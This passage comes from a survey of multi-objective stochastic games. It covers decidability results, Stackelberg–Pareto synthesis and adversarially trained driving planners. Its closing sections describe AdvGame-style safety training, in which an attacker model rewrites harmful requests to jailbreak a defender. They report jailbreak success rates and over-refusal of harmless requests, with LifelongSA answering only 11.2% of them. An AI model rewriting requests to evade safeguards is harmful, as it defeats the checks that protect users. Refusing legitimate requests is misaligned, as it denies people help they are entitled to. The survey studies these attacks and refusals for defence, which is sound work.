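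If a game is determined, its frontier is easier to compute. Brenguier and Forejt use the fact that if the opponent has a fixed plan that prevents the player from meeting a list of limits, it also has one that uses no memory or randomness. There are only finitely many plans of this simpler kind. Fixing any one of them leaves an ordinary MDP, whose frontier existing methods can find, and a list of limits is achievable in the game exactly when it is achievable in every one of these MDPs. The method takes exponential time because each extra state where the opponent has two choices doubles the number of plans.

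For stopping games, one can also test whether the shortcut is valid. In the depot game, the opponent's two simple plans are to always choose north or always choose south, and 50% for each depot is achievable against both. But the rules for combining sets allow only pairs that add up to 50%. Because these answers differ, the game is undetermined and the shortcut's answer is wrong.

### What an algorithm can decide

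Value iteration can get as close to the frontier as the planner likes, but may never settle whether a vector exactly on it is achievable. A planner with some slack in the limits can live with this. The exact question has a patchwork of answers:

| Aim | Lotteries allowed? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate the frontier for any number of limits | yes | possible in stopping games |
| Decide whether two limits are achievable together | yes | decidable in stopping and discounted games |
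| Decide the same for three or more limits | yes | open in 2021 |
| Decide whether several limits are achievable together | no | undecidable, even in stopping games |

For two limits, Brenguier and Forejt prove that the true frontier in a stopping game has only finitely many corners. If it had infinitely many, they would crowd together around some point. The same crowding, with the same slope, would have to appear at one of the successor states, then at one of that state's successors, and eventually back at a state already visited. Brenguier and Forejt follow the slopes around this loop and reach a contradiction.

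An algorithm can then check whether sets with one corner each solve the equations for every state, then sets with two corners, and so on. Each check is a question about ordinary arithmetic with real numbers, which a computer can answer, and the search always ends. But the proof gives no limit on how long the search takes, so the result is of more theoretical than practical interest. The proof also doesn't extend easily to three objectives, because it relies on the slope of a curve, and with three objectives the frontier is a surface.

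Chen and colleagues proved the undecidability result by making the controller imitate a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will halt. The controller represents a count of c by the probability 2/(3 × 2ᶜ), so it adds one by halving the probability. The opponent's checks catch any mistake, much as in the game with three exits. The controller can meet all six of its limits exactly when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm that could always decide whether the limits can be met could also decide whether the machine halts.

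The proof depends on forbidding lotteries, and Chen and colleagues left the case with lotteries open. There are practical reasons for the restriction. Winkler and Weininger mention medicine and product design as fields where a randomised plan may be unacceptable or make no sense.

### Meeting one goal out of several

Sometimes it is enough to meet one of several limits. Suppose the controller in the depot game needs at least one depot to have a 75% or better chance of getting the delivery. If the controller commits first, the opponent can use the opposite odds and hold both depots to 50%. If the opponent commits first, the controller can favour the same depot as the opponent, which raises that depot's chance to at least 75%.

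The achievable set is always convex when all the limits have to hold, but here only one does, and the frontier has a dent. By always choosing south, the controller can guarantee that either the north depot gets the delivery for certain or the south depot gets it at least half the time. By always choosing north, it can guarantee the reverse. But it can't guarantee the midpoint, where at least one depot would get the delivery at least 75% of the time. Mixing the two choices doesn't help, because it makes both depots less likely to do well.

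Chen and colleagues prove that a strategy meets at least one of the limits, up to an arbitrarily small error, exactly when it meets a single limit on some weighted sum of the objectives. The controller therefore needs neither randomness nor memory when the objectives are total rewards. Deciding whether it can succeed is NP-complete, so a proposed strategy is quick to check, but finding one may be slow.

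Winkler and Weininger study goals of reaching some states or avoiding others, and the details matter a good deal:

- If play ends as soon as it reaches a target, the problem is again NP-complete.
- If play can pass through targets and continue, the controller may need 2ⁿ − 1 memory states for n goals, or 1,023 for ten goals. The problem is then PSPACE-hard.
- If the controller has to achieve one of its goals with certainty, it can simply test each goal separately, which is fast.

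These results assume that both players can use lotteries. Forbidding lotteries to both sides can help the controller, but it makes the problem harder to solve. Suppose the opponent first names a depot, and a fair coin then decides whether the delivery goes there or the controller chooses. Without lotteries, the controller can guarantee that one particular depot is supplied by copying the opponent's choice, but it has to remember which depot the opponent named. In general, whether the controller can reach at least one target with a required probability becomes undecidable.

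Real requirements may combine conditions using both "and" and "or". Chen and colleagues give the example of a system that may use up to 10 units of energy if it succeeds at least 70% of the time, or up to 50 units if it succeeds at least 99% of the time. Deciding whether a controller can meet such a combination is PSPACE-hard in general.

### A car on village roads

In *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2013) presented what they described as the first application of these games. They took their driving tasks from the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for self-driving cars, and road maps from OpenStreetMap.

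On each stretch of road, chance first draws a set of at most two possible hazards. The longer the road, the likelier a hazard. The opponent picks one hazard from the set, and the car chooses how to react:

| Hazard | Possible reactions and their chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | brake 1%, change lane 3%, honk 4% |
| Traffic jam | honk 1%, make a U-turn 2% |
| Obstacle | change lane 2%, make a U-turn 2% |

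A reaction that the road doesn't allow, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road, counts as a traffic violation and ends the trip. If there is no accident or violation, the car chooses its next road.

The car's three objectives were to reach its destination facing the right way, avoid accidents, and collect points for road quality, which depended on the type and length of each road. The chosen target was a 70% chance of arriving, a 70% chance of avoiding accidents, and an expected quality score of 6. The program found strategies for two English villages: Charlton-on-Otmoor, with 43 stretches of road and 501 states, and Islip, with 125 stretches and 1,527 states.

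The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so the program rounded the sets to a grid and made the grid finer as it ran. It always rounded down, so it could understate a guarantee but never overstate it.

The car's controller turns the frontier into driving decisions by storing a promise, which is a corner of the set for the car's present state. When the car moves, the controller picks a new promise for the next state at random, so that the new promises plus any reward just collected are on average at least as good as the old promise. In the earlier example with two successors, a controller with the promise (2, 2) tosses a coin to choose between (3, 1) and (1, 3). Because the game is certain to end, the car's expected totals match the original promise. Randomising the memory in this way keeps the strategy compact, whereas a strategy that randomises only its moves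 may need exponential or even infinite memory.

Some of the resulting routes included roads that led away from the destination, because the car had to arrive only 70% of the time and could collect quality points on the way. This is a general risk of average targets, since a strategy may use all the slack they leave. Nobody would accept a real car with a 30% chance of an accident on each trip, so the study demonstrates the method rather than a design for a safe car.

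The opponent was also rather weak. When the road allows the best reaction, a pedestrian or a jam carries a 1% risk and an obstacle carries 2%, so a hostile choice of hazard adds at most one percentage point to the risk. Chen and colleagues drew the route maps for an environment that picks hazards uniformly at random, not for a hostile one. The guarantee does cover the worst choices, but these games were far smaller than those later solved by ranking the goals strictly.

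### Current tools and uncertain odds

The driving program extended PRISM-games, software that checks models of stochastic games and constructs strategies for them. By 2017, the tool's main features included multi-objective and compositional methods (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017, *PRISM-games*). A compositional method builds strategies for the parts of a system and combines them, which can avoid calculating over every joint state.

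The tool's developers also worked on objectives other than expected totals. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Long-Run Objectives*, by Basset, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, constructs strategies that keep several long-run averages above their thresholds with probability one, up to a small error. This is a stronger guarantee than keeping the expected averages above those thresholds. *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, by Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche, extends the approach to ratios, which would suit a goal such as fuel per kilometre.

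According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022), PRISM-games can also handle games in which the players move at the same time, and can look for equilibria between players with different aims. Each player in those equilibria has a single objective, so this is a different problem from that of one controller with several objectives.

All these games assume that the odds of chance events are known. Castro and D'Argenio (2025) drop that assumption in *Polytopal Stochastic Games*. The odds need only satisfy a set of linear inequalities, such as "the wheels slip between 10% and 30% of the time", and one of the players picks odds within those bounds at every move. In their example, one robot tries to cross a field while another tries to catch it. Mud and slopes may make either robot slide, and the pursuer picks the odds of sliding within the bounds.

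The player can choose from infinitely many odds but needs to consider only the extreme ones, at the corners of the region that the inequalities allow. This leaves an ordinary finite game. The number of corners can be exponential, though Castro and D'Argenio expect this to have only a mild effect in practice. The game is determined, neither player needs memory or randomization, and the problem stays in NP ∩ coNP, like an ordinary stochastic game with one objective.

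These results cover one objective at a time. For several objectives, value iteration on the sets of limits should work if each extreme set of odds is treated as a move by the opponent, followed by a chance state. Suppose chance leads to (3, 1) with a probability between 25% and 75%, and otherwise to (1, 3). The two extremes give averages of (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so the controller can guarantee (2.5, 2.5). This lies between the guarantees of (2, 2) with known even odds and (3, 3) if the opponent had a free choice.

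In larger games, though, this calculation assumes the controller can see which odds the opponent has picked and adjust its later moves. A driver usually sees only that the car has slid, not how likely the slide was. Without that information, the guarantees may be weaker, and the problem is closer to robust constrained MDPs, where finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard.

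## Whether the opponent should be assumed hostile to every goal

A worst-case guarantee assumes that the opponent's only aim is to defeat the controller's goals, and security levels assume a separate opponent for each goal. Most real opponents have other aims. In the racing experiment, for example, the two cars had opposite interests in progress, but a crash counted against both. A designer who knows the opponent's aims can sometimes guarantee more than the worst case allows, but the guarantee fails if the designer is wrong about those aims.

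### The case for assuming the worst

A worst-case guarantee also covers every weaker opponent, such as one who is lazy, badly informed or busy with something else. The controller doesn't have to find out what the opponent wants, and the guarantee still holds if the opponent hides its aims or changes them later.

Full hostility is also convenient, because the designer avoids the many equilibria that can arise when both players have aims of their own.

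A "weaker" opponent here is one with fewer available moves, whatever its intentions. The safety guarantee covers only the moves in the model, just as a guarantee against a bounded disturbance holds only within those bounds. An opponent with no hostile intent can therefore cause more damage by making a move the model left out than a hostile opponent can by making only modeled moves.

### Preparing for an enemy who isn't there

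In *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)*, Bruyère, Fievet and colleagues (2022) call the fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction", because a real environment usually consists of components with their own objectives. Preparing for hostility that doesn't exist can significantly reduce performance.

Suppose the weather determines the column in the game of delays and harms, and column 1 comes up on nine days in ten. A convoy that always plays row 1 averages 0.4 hours of delay and 0.4 units of harm a day. A convoy that minimises its worst-case delay, by playing row 1 a third of the time, averages two hours and 0.93 units. Guarding against an adversary therefore adds 1.6 hours of delay and about half a unit of harm a day, even though there is no adversary in this case.

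Now suppose that on a share h of the days an enemy, rather than the weather, chooses the column and always picks column 2, and that the convoy can't tell which days these are. Column 1 then comes up on 0.9(1 − h) of the days. Row 1 is better on both goals as long as this is more than half, so the cautious lottery does better on average only if the enemy acts on more than 4/9 of the days (about 44%). But with row 1, the convoy loses four hours and suffers four units of harm on each of the enemy's days, and a convoy that couldn't survive such a day should become cautious at a much lower h.

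### An opponent with several goals of its own

Bruyère and colleagues study a case between a fully hostile opponent and a known one. In their Stackelberg–Pareto games, the controller has one goal and announces a strategy, and the opponent has several goals and replies to that strategy. The opponent may pick any Pareto-optimal reply, meaning that no other reply would meet all the same goals and at least one more. The controller needs a strategy that wins against every such reply.

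The designer therefore has to know the opponent's goals, but not how much it values each one. Letting the controller move first is reasonable because engineers usually fix its program before deploying it.

Bruyère and colleagues give a small example in which the opponent has three goals. Play goes as follows:

1. The opponent leaves by exit A or carries on.
2. If it carries on, it leaves by exit B or enters a junction.
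3. At the junction, the controller takes exit D or a side road.
4. On the side road, the opponent takes exit C or returns to the junction.

| Outcome | Opponent's goals met | Does the controller win? |
|---|---|---|
| Exit A | 3 | no |
| Exit B | 1 | no |
| Exit C | 2 and 3 | yes |
| Exit D | 1 and 2 | yes |
| Circling for ever | 2 | no |

A fully hostile opponent takes exit A at once, and the controller loses without making a move. Under the zero-sum analysis, the controller therefore has no reason to prefer one strategy over another.

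An opponent that cares only about its own three goals may have better things to do than take exit A, depending on what the controller announces:

| Controller's plan at the junction | Opponent's Pareto-optimal outcomes | Result for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the side road | exit B, exit C | may lose |
| Always take exit D | exit A, exit D | may lose |
| Take the side road first, then exit D | exit C, exit D | always wins |

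If the controller always takes the side road, the opponent can't reach exit D, so exit B is its only way to meet goal 1. If the controller always takes exit D, exit A is the opponent's only way to meet goal 3. The third plan makes both good exits, C and D, available. Exit C beats exit A because it meets goal 2 as well as goal 3, and exit D beats exit B in the same way. To follow this plan, the controller has to remember whether it has been at the junction before, and no plan without memory works.

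### How much depends on the opponent's goals

The winning plan relies on the opponent wanting to meet goal 2, which it does by entering the junction. If the opponent doesn't care about goal 2, exit C is worth no more to it than exit A, and exit D is worth no more than exit B. The controller has to win even when the opponent is indifferent, so the plan fails. Every other plan also fails, because no outcome meets both goal 1 and goal 3.

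Adding a goal can be just as damaging. Suppose the opponent has a fourth goal, to make the controller lose. A reply that lets the controller win fails this goal, so it cannot dominate a reply that defeats the controller. If any reply defeats the controller, then at least one such reply is Pareto-optimal. The controller is therefore safe only if it wins against every possible reply, which is the zero-sum problem again.

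This argument holds for every game of this kind. Even if making the controller fail is only one of the opponent's ten goals, the controller must again plan for the full worst case, because Pareto-optimality doesn't limit how much the opponent would give up to do harm. The method is therefore useful when the designer is confident that the opponent gains nothing from the controller's failure in itself, which is a fair assumption about most other drivers but a poor one about a burglar.

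### When waiting changes the opponent's choice

The controller can influence an opponent more if the opponent cares about cost. In *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis with Quantitative Reachability Objectives*, Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem (2023) study games in which both sides want to reach their targets at low cost. In their example, the controller must reach its target at a cost of at most 5, and the opponent chooses between two roads.

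On one road, the opponent reaches its target 1 at a cost of 4, then picks one of two branches that both lead to its target 3. The lower-cost branch reaches target 3 at a cost of 7 and passes the controller's target on the way, within the limit. The higher-cost branch misses the controller's target. An opponent that wants to keep its cost low takes the first branch.

The other road is more dangerous for the controller. At its end, the opponent chooses between target 1, which it can reach at a cost of only 3, and target 2, which is also the controller's target. Target 1 costs less here than on the first road, so going straight to it is Pareto-optimal for the opponent. If the opponent does this, the controller never reaches its own target.

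The controller can prevent this by waiting once at a stop it controls on the second road, which adds 1 to the cost. Target 1 then costs 4 on both roads, but the first road also leads to target 3, so the opponent no longer has a good reason to go to target 1 by the second road. Each of the opponent's Pareto-optimal replies now takes play to the controller's target in time. If the players cared only about which targets they reached, waiting would change nothing, and Brihaye and colleagues show that no strategy would work for the controller.

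### Harder to compute, and harder with more players

These games are much harder to solve than their zero-sum versions. If the controller only wants to reach a target and the opponent only wants to stop it, an algorithm can solve the game in time proportional to the size of the map. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the version where the opponent has several goals is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. Brihaye and colleagues prove the same for games with costs.

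The outlook is better in practice because the exponential growth comes from a few parameters, such as the number of goals the opponent has, which Bruyère and colleagues expect to be small. Their algorithm turns the question into a zero-sum game between a Prover, who tries to show that the controller has a winning strategy, and a Challenger, who tries to refute it.

A single opponent with several goals can represent several parties who cooperate and agree on trade-offs. In a related approach called rational synthesis, each party has one goal and they settle into an equilibrium. According to Brihaye and colleagues, neither problem is a special case of the other.

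If every player has several goals, each player's available trade-offs depend on what the others do. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. Each signal balances the number of cars it lets through against fairness between its queues. Cars that leave one junction join the queues at the next, so nobody can work out the best trade-offs for one signal without knowing how the other will operate.

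Lin and colleagues extend Shapley's theorem, which links equilibria to weighted sums, to games of this kind with many states. For cases where the weights are not known in advance, they propose an algorithm that explores first and then computes an equilibrium for any weights supplied later. But all the players have to explore together under a common reward, and a real rival would have no reason to join in, so the algorithm is better suited to simulations and to systems with a single owner.

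### A driving planner trained against hostile traffic

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much ordinary performance self-driving cars lose when they are prepared for hostility. The planner generates a car's movements one step at a time, much as a language model generates words. A world model, trained on recorded traffic, predicts what other road users will do, and the researchers turned this model into the opponent.

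The game is zero-sum, and its payoff is a weighted sum of progress and safety. The adversary tries to lower the sum, whether by reducing progress or safety. To keep the contest realistic, at most two road users in a scene may be hostile, and the planner has to stay close to Plan-R1, a reference planner that had no adversarial training.

Training used 90,000 scenes and had two stages:

1. The researchers froze the reference planner and trained the world model to attack it. A selector picked the most threatening road user, and added a second only if the pair seemed likely to do more damage than the first alone. To find out how much each attacker contributed, the program replayed the scene with that attacker driving normally.
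2. They then froze the adversary and trained the planner to do better than the reference planner under the same attacks, with extra weight on the attacks it handled worst by comparison. Penalties discouraged it from changing its behaviour in normal traffic or scoring lower there. The program also adjusted the weights on collisions and leaving the road according to how far each exceeded its limit, much like Lagrange multipliers.

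The ordinary tests came from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, and InterPlan, which adds rarer conflicts such as accident sites. The last row is the researchers' own set of 80 scenes with jaywalkers. Scores are out of 100.

| Ordinary test | Plan-R1 | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan hard scenes, others replay recordings | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| nuPlan hard scenes, others react | 77.20 | 78.48 |
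| nuPlan random scenes, others replay recordings | 91.23 | 91.24 |
| nuPlan random scenes, others react | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| Jaywalkers | 34.89 | 40.70 |

Robustness doesn't seem to lower these overall scores. There are also other ways to handle rare conflicts. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 69.64 on InterPlan and 45.93 on the jaywalker scenes, although it did worse on the hard nuPlan scenes.

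A cost appears when the same hard scenes run with the world model driving the other road users, and the score is broken down:

| Score | Plan-R1, normal traffic | Plan-R1, hostile traffic | Trained planner, normal traffic | Trained planner, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75.86 | 71.71 | 77.67 | 74.53 |
| Progress | 87.93 | 82.83 | 83.60 | 79.07 |
| Avoiding collisions | 89.15 | 88.24 | 93.38 | 91.54 |
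| Time to collision | 79.41 | 73.16 | 80.51 | 77.94 |

In normal traffic, the trained planner scores 4.3 points lower on progress and 4.2 points higher on avoiding collisions. Its overall score is higher, so the trade counts as an improvement on this benchmark, but that depends on how the benchmark combines the two scores.

Hostile traffic lowers the trained planner's overall score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 for Plan-R1. Most of the advantage comes from keeping a safer time margin. The trained planner's collision score falls by 1.8 points, compared with 0.9 for Plan-R1, but remains higher.

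### How hostile should the training be?

Nie and colleagues also changed parts of the training one at a time. In the scores below, the other road users repeat their recorded movements in the hard scenes and react in the random ones.

| Training | Hard scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| No protection of normal driving | 80.20 | 88.60 |
| No extra weight on the worst attacks | 76.80 | 90.60 |
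| Two attackers in 52% of scenes instead of 34% | 79.20 | 90.15 |
| Planner and adversary trained at the same time | 78.30 | 89.30 |
| No adversary | 77.45 | 90.04 |

The second row shows most clearly how unrestrained adversarial training harms performance. Without the penalties that protect normal driving, the planner loses 2.1 points on random scenes and gains almost nothing on hard ones.

Making the adversary bring in a partner more often lowered both scores and slightly worsened the planner's results even in the scenes where the attacks hurt it most. The differences are small, given that repeated runs of the full method varied by about 0.4 points on the hard scenes, but they don't support the idea that training against a more hostile opponent always produces a better planner. Training against attacks without extra weight on the worst ones did no better on hard scenes than training without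 an adversary. Training both sides at once took more than twice as much computing, and one of the three runs failed.

The adversary was fairly mild. When it drove the traffic for seven different planners, their average score fell only from 70.24 to 67.46. Feasibility checks rejected about half of its proposed moves and replaced them with normal driving. It also stopped learning after training against the reference planner, so it could not adapt to weaknesses specific to the new one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the worst adversary for every planner, that they can't directly observe which feasible attacks it misses, and that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety. The study also doesn't establish how the planner would handle three hostile drivers.

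Like the opponent's own goals in a Stackelberg–Pareto game, the checks on realism rule out moves that no driver would make. But they don't give other drivers a reason to avoid a crash. A real driver who cuts in will usually brake if the other car doesn't yield. A planner trained against drivers without that motive may learn to give way too readily. The planner's lower progress in normal traffic fits this explanation, though the study didn't test it.

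### A language model trained against an attacker

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) reject the zero-sum assumption in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their method, AdvGame, trains two language models together, an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. The defender sees only the rewritten version. It should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject.

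In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain whenever the defender did badly. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, since it could succeed by getting the defender to produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the wrong kind of good answer. The attacker wants compliance with a harmful request and deflection of a harmless one. Some made-up scores for a harmful request show the difference:

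| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With zero-sum rewards, the attacker gains as much from making the defender produce gibberish as from making it comply with a harmful request. If gibberish is easier to cause, the attacker will concentrate on it, and the defender will get little practice against attacks that elicit harmful compliance. In AdvGame, the attacker gains nothing from gibberish. It still works against both safety and usefulness, but only by getting the defender to mistake harmful requests for benign ones, or benign ones for harmful ones.

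Few real users try to get a harmless request refused, so half of the attacker's job doesn't correspond to a common threat. That half exists to stop the defender from becoming safe by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

Paulus and colleagues also argue that the game has a unique equilibrium, but their argument lets the defender's best answer depend on the original request, which the real defender never sees. This matters because a defender that always knew which requests were harmful could be both safe and useful. As in the game of delays and harms, much of the conflict between safety and usefulness comes from not knowing what the other side is doing.

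### What AdvGame gained and lost

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with the original model and with Self-RedTeam, an earlier zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Usefulness (higher is better)* | | | |
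| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 |
| Open-ended tasks (ArenaHard) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |
| Open-ended tasks (AlpacaEval2) | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 68.1 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Harmless requests that resemble attacks, answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| *Success of prepared attacks (lower is better)* | | | |
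| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| *Success of attacks that adapt to the model (lower is better)* | | | |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

AdvGame greatly improves safety with a modest loss in usefulness. It loses 3.6 points on difficult reasoning and refuses about one in eighteen harmless requests that look like attacks, but it does better than the original model on one of the two tests of open-ended tasks.

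Helpfulness dropped much more for another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, it answered 98.8% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, and afterward it answered only 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the attacker, which started from a weaker model and may have produced too few difficult harmless requests for the defender to learn from.

Other defences have an even worse trade-off between safety and usefulness. LifelongSA, which also trains an attacker and a defender, held the success rate of prepared attacks below 1.5% on all seven tests. But it answered only 11.2% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, and scored 4.4 on ArenaHard, compared with 41.0 for AdvGame on Llama. The two started from slightly different versions of Llama, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of that size.

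### Did dropping the zero-sum assumption help?

The results don't settle whether the opponent should be assumed hostile to every goal, because no experiment changed only the attacker's reward. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also learns from numerical scores. They differ mainly in that AdvGame uses separate attacker and defender models and its game isn't zero-sum.

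| Version (Qwen) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with numerical scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Full method, attacker not trained to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Full method, judge rates answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Full method, no averaging of recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

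Together, the two changes roughly halve the success of attacks on WildJailbreak but make little difference on HarmBench and DAN. The rest of AdvGame's lead seems to come largely from how its models are trained. In the full method, a judge compares two answers side by side, and a running average of recent versions of each model generates the training examples. Removing either feature worsens the results more than replacing the trained attacker with one trained only to write in the right format. The argument about gibberish is plausible, but these figures are only weak evidence for it.

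They also show that much of the protection doesn't require a strong opponent. Even with an untrained attacker, the attack success rate on HarmBench falls from 31.6% for the original model to 5.1%. Training the attacker matters more on WildJailbreak, where it cuts the rate from 16.6% to 8.5%.

*MAGIC* (2026) treats a similar contest as a sequential game. It trains the attacker and defender in turn, each while the other stays fixed, and the attacker learns to anticipate the defender's best reply. The attacker therefore leads, whereas the controller leads in a Stackelberg–Pareto game.

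AdvGame's attacker writes only in natural language, and penalties keep it close to its starting model. The defender therefore doesn't practice against other kinds of attack, and this shows in the results for GCG, which attacks with unreadable text. AdvGame does slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG, and one attack in four still succeeds. The Qwen experiments also started the attacker and defender from the same model, so they don't show how the defender would hold up against an attacker trained with a much more capable model.
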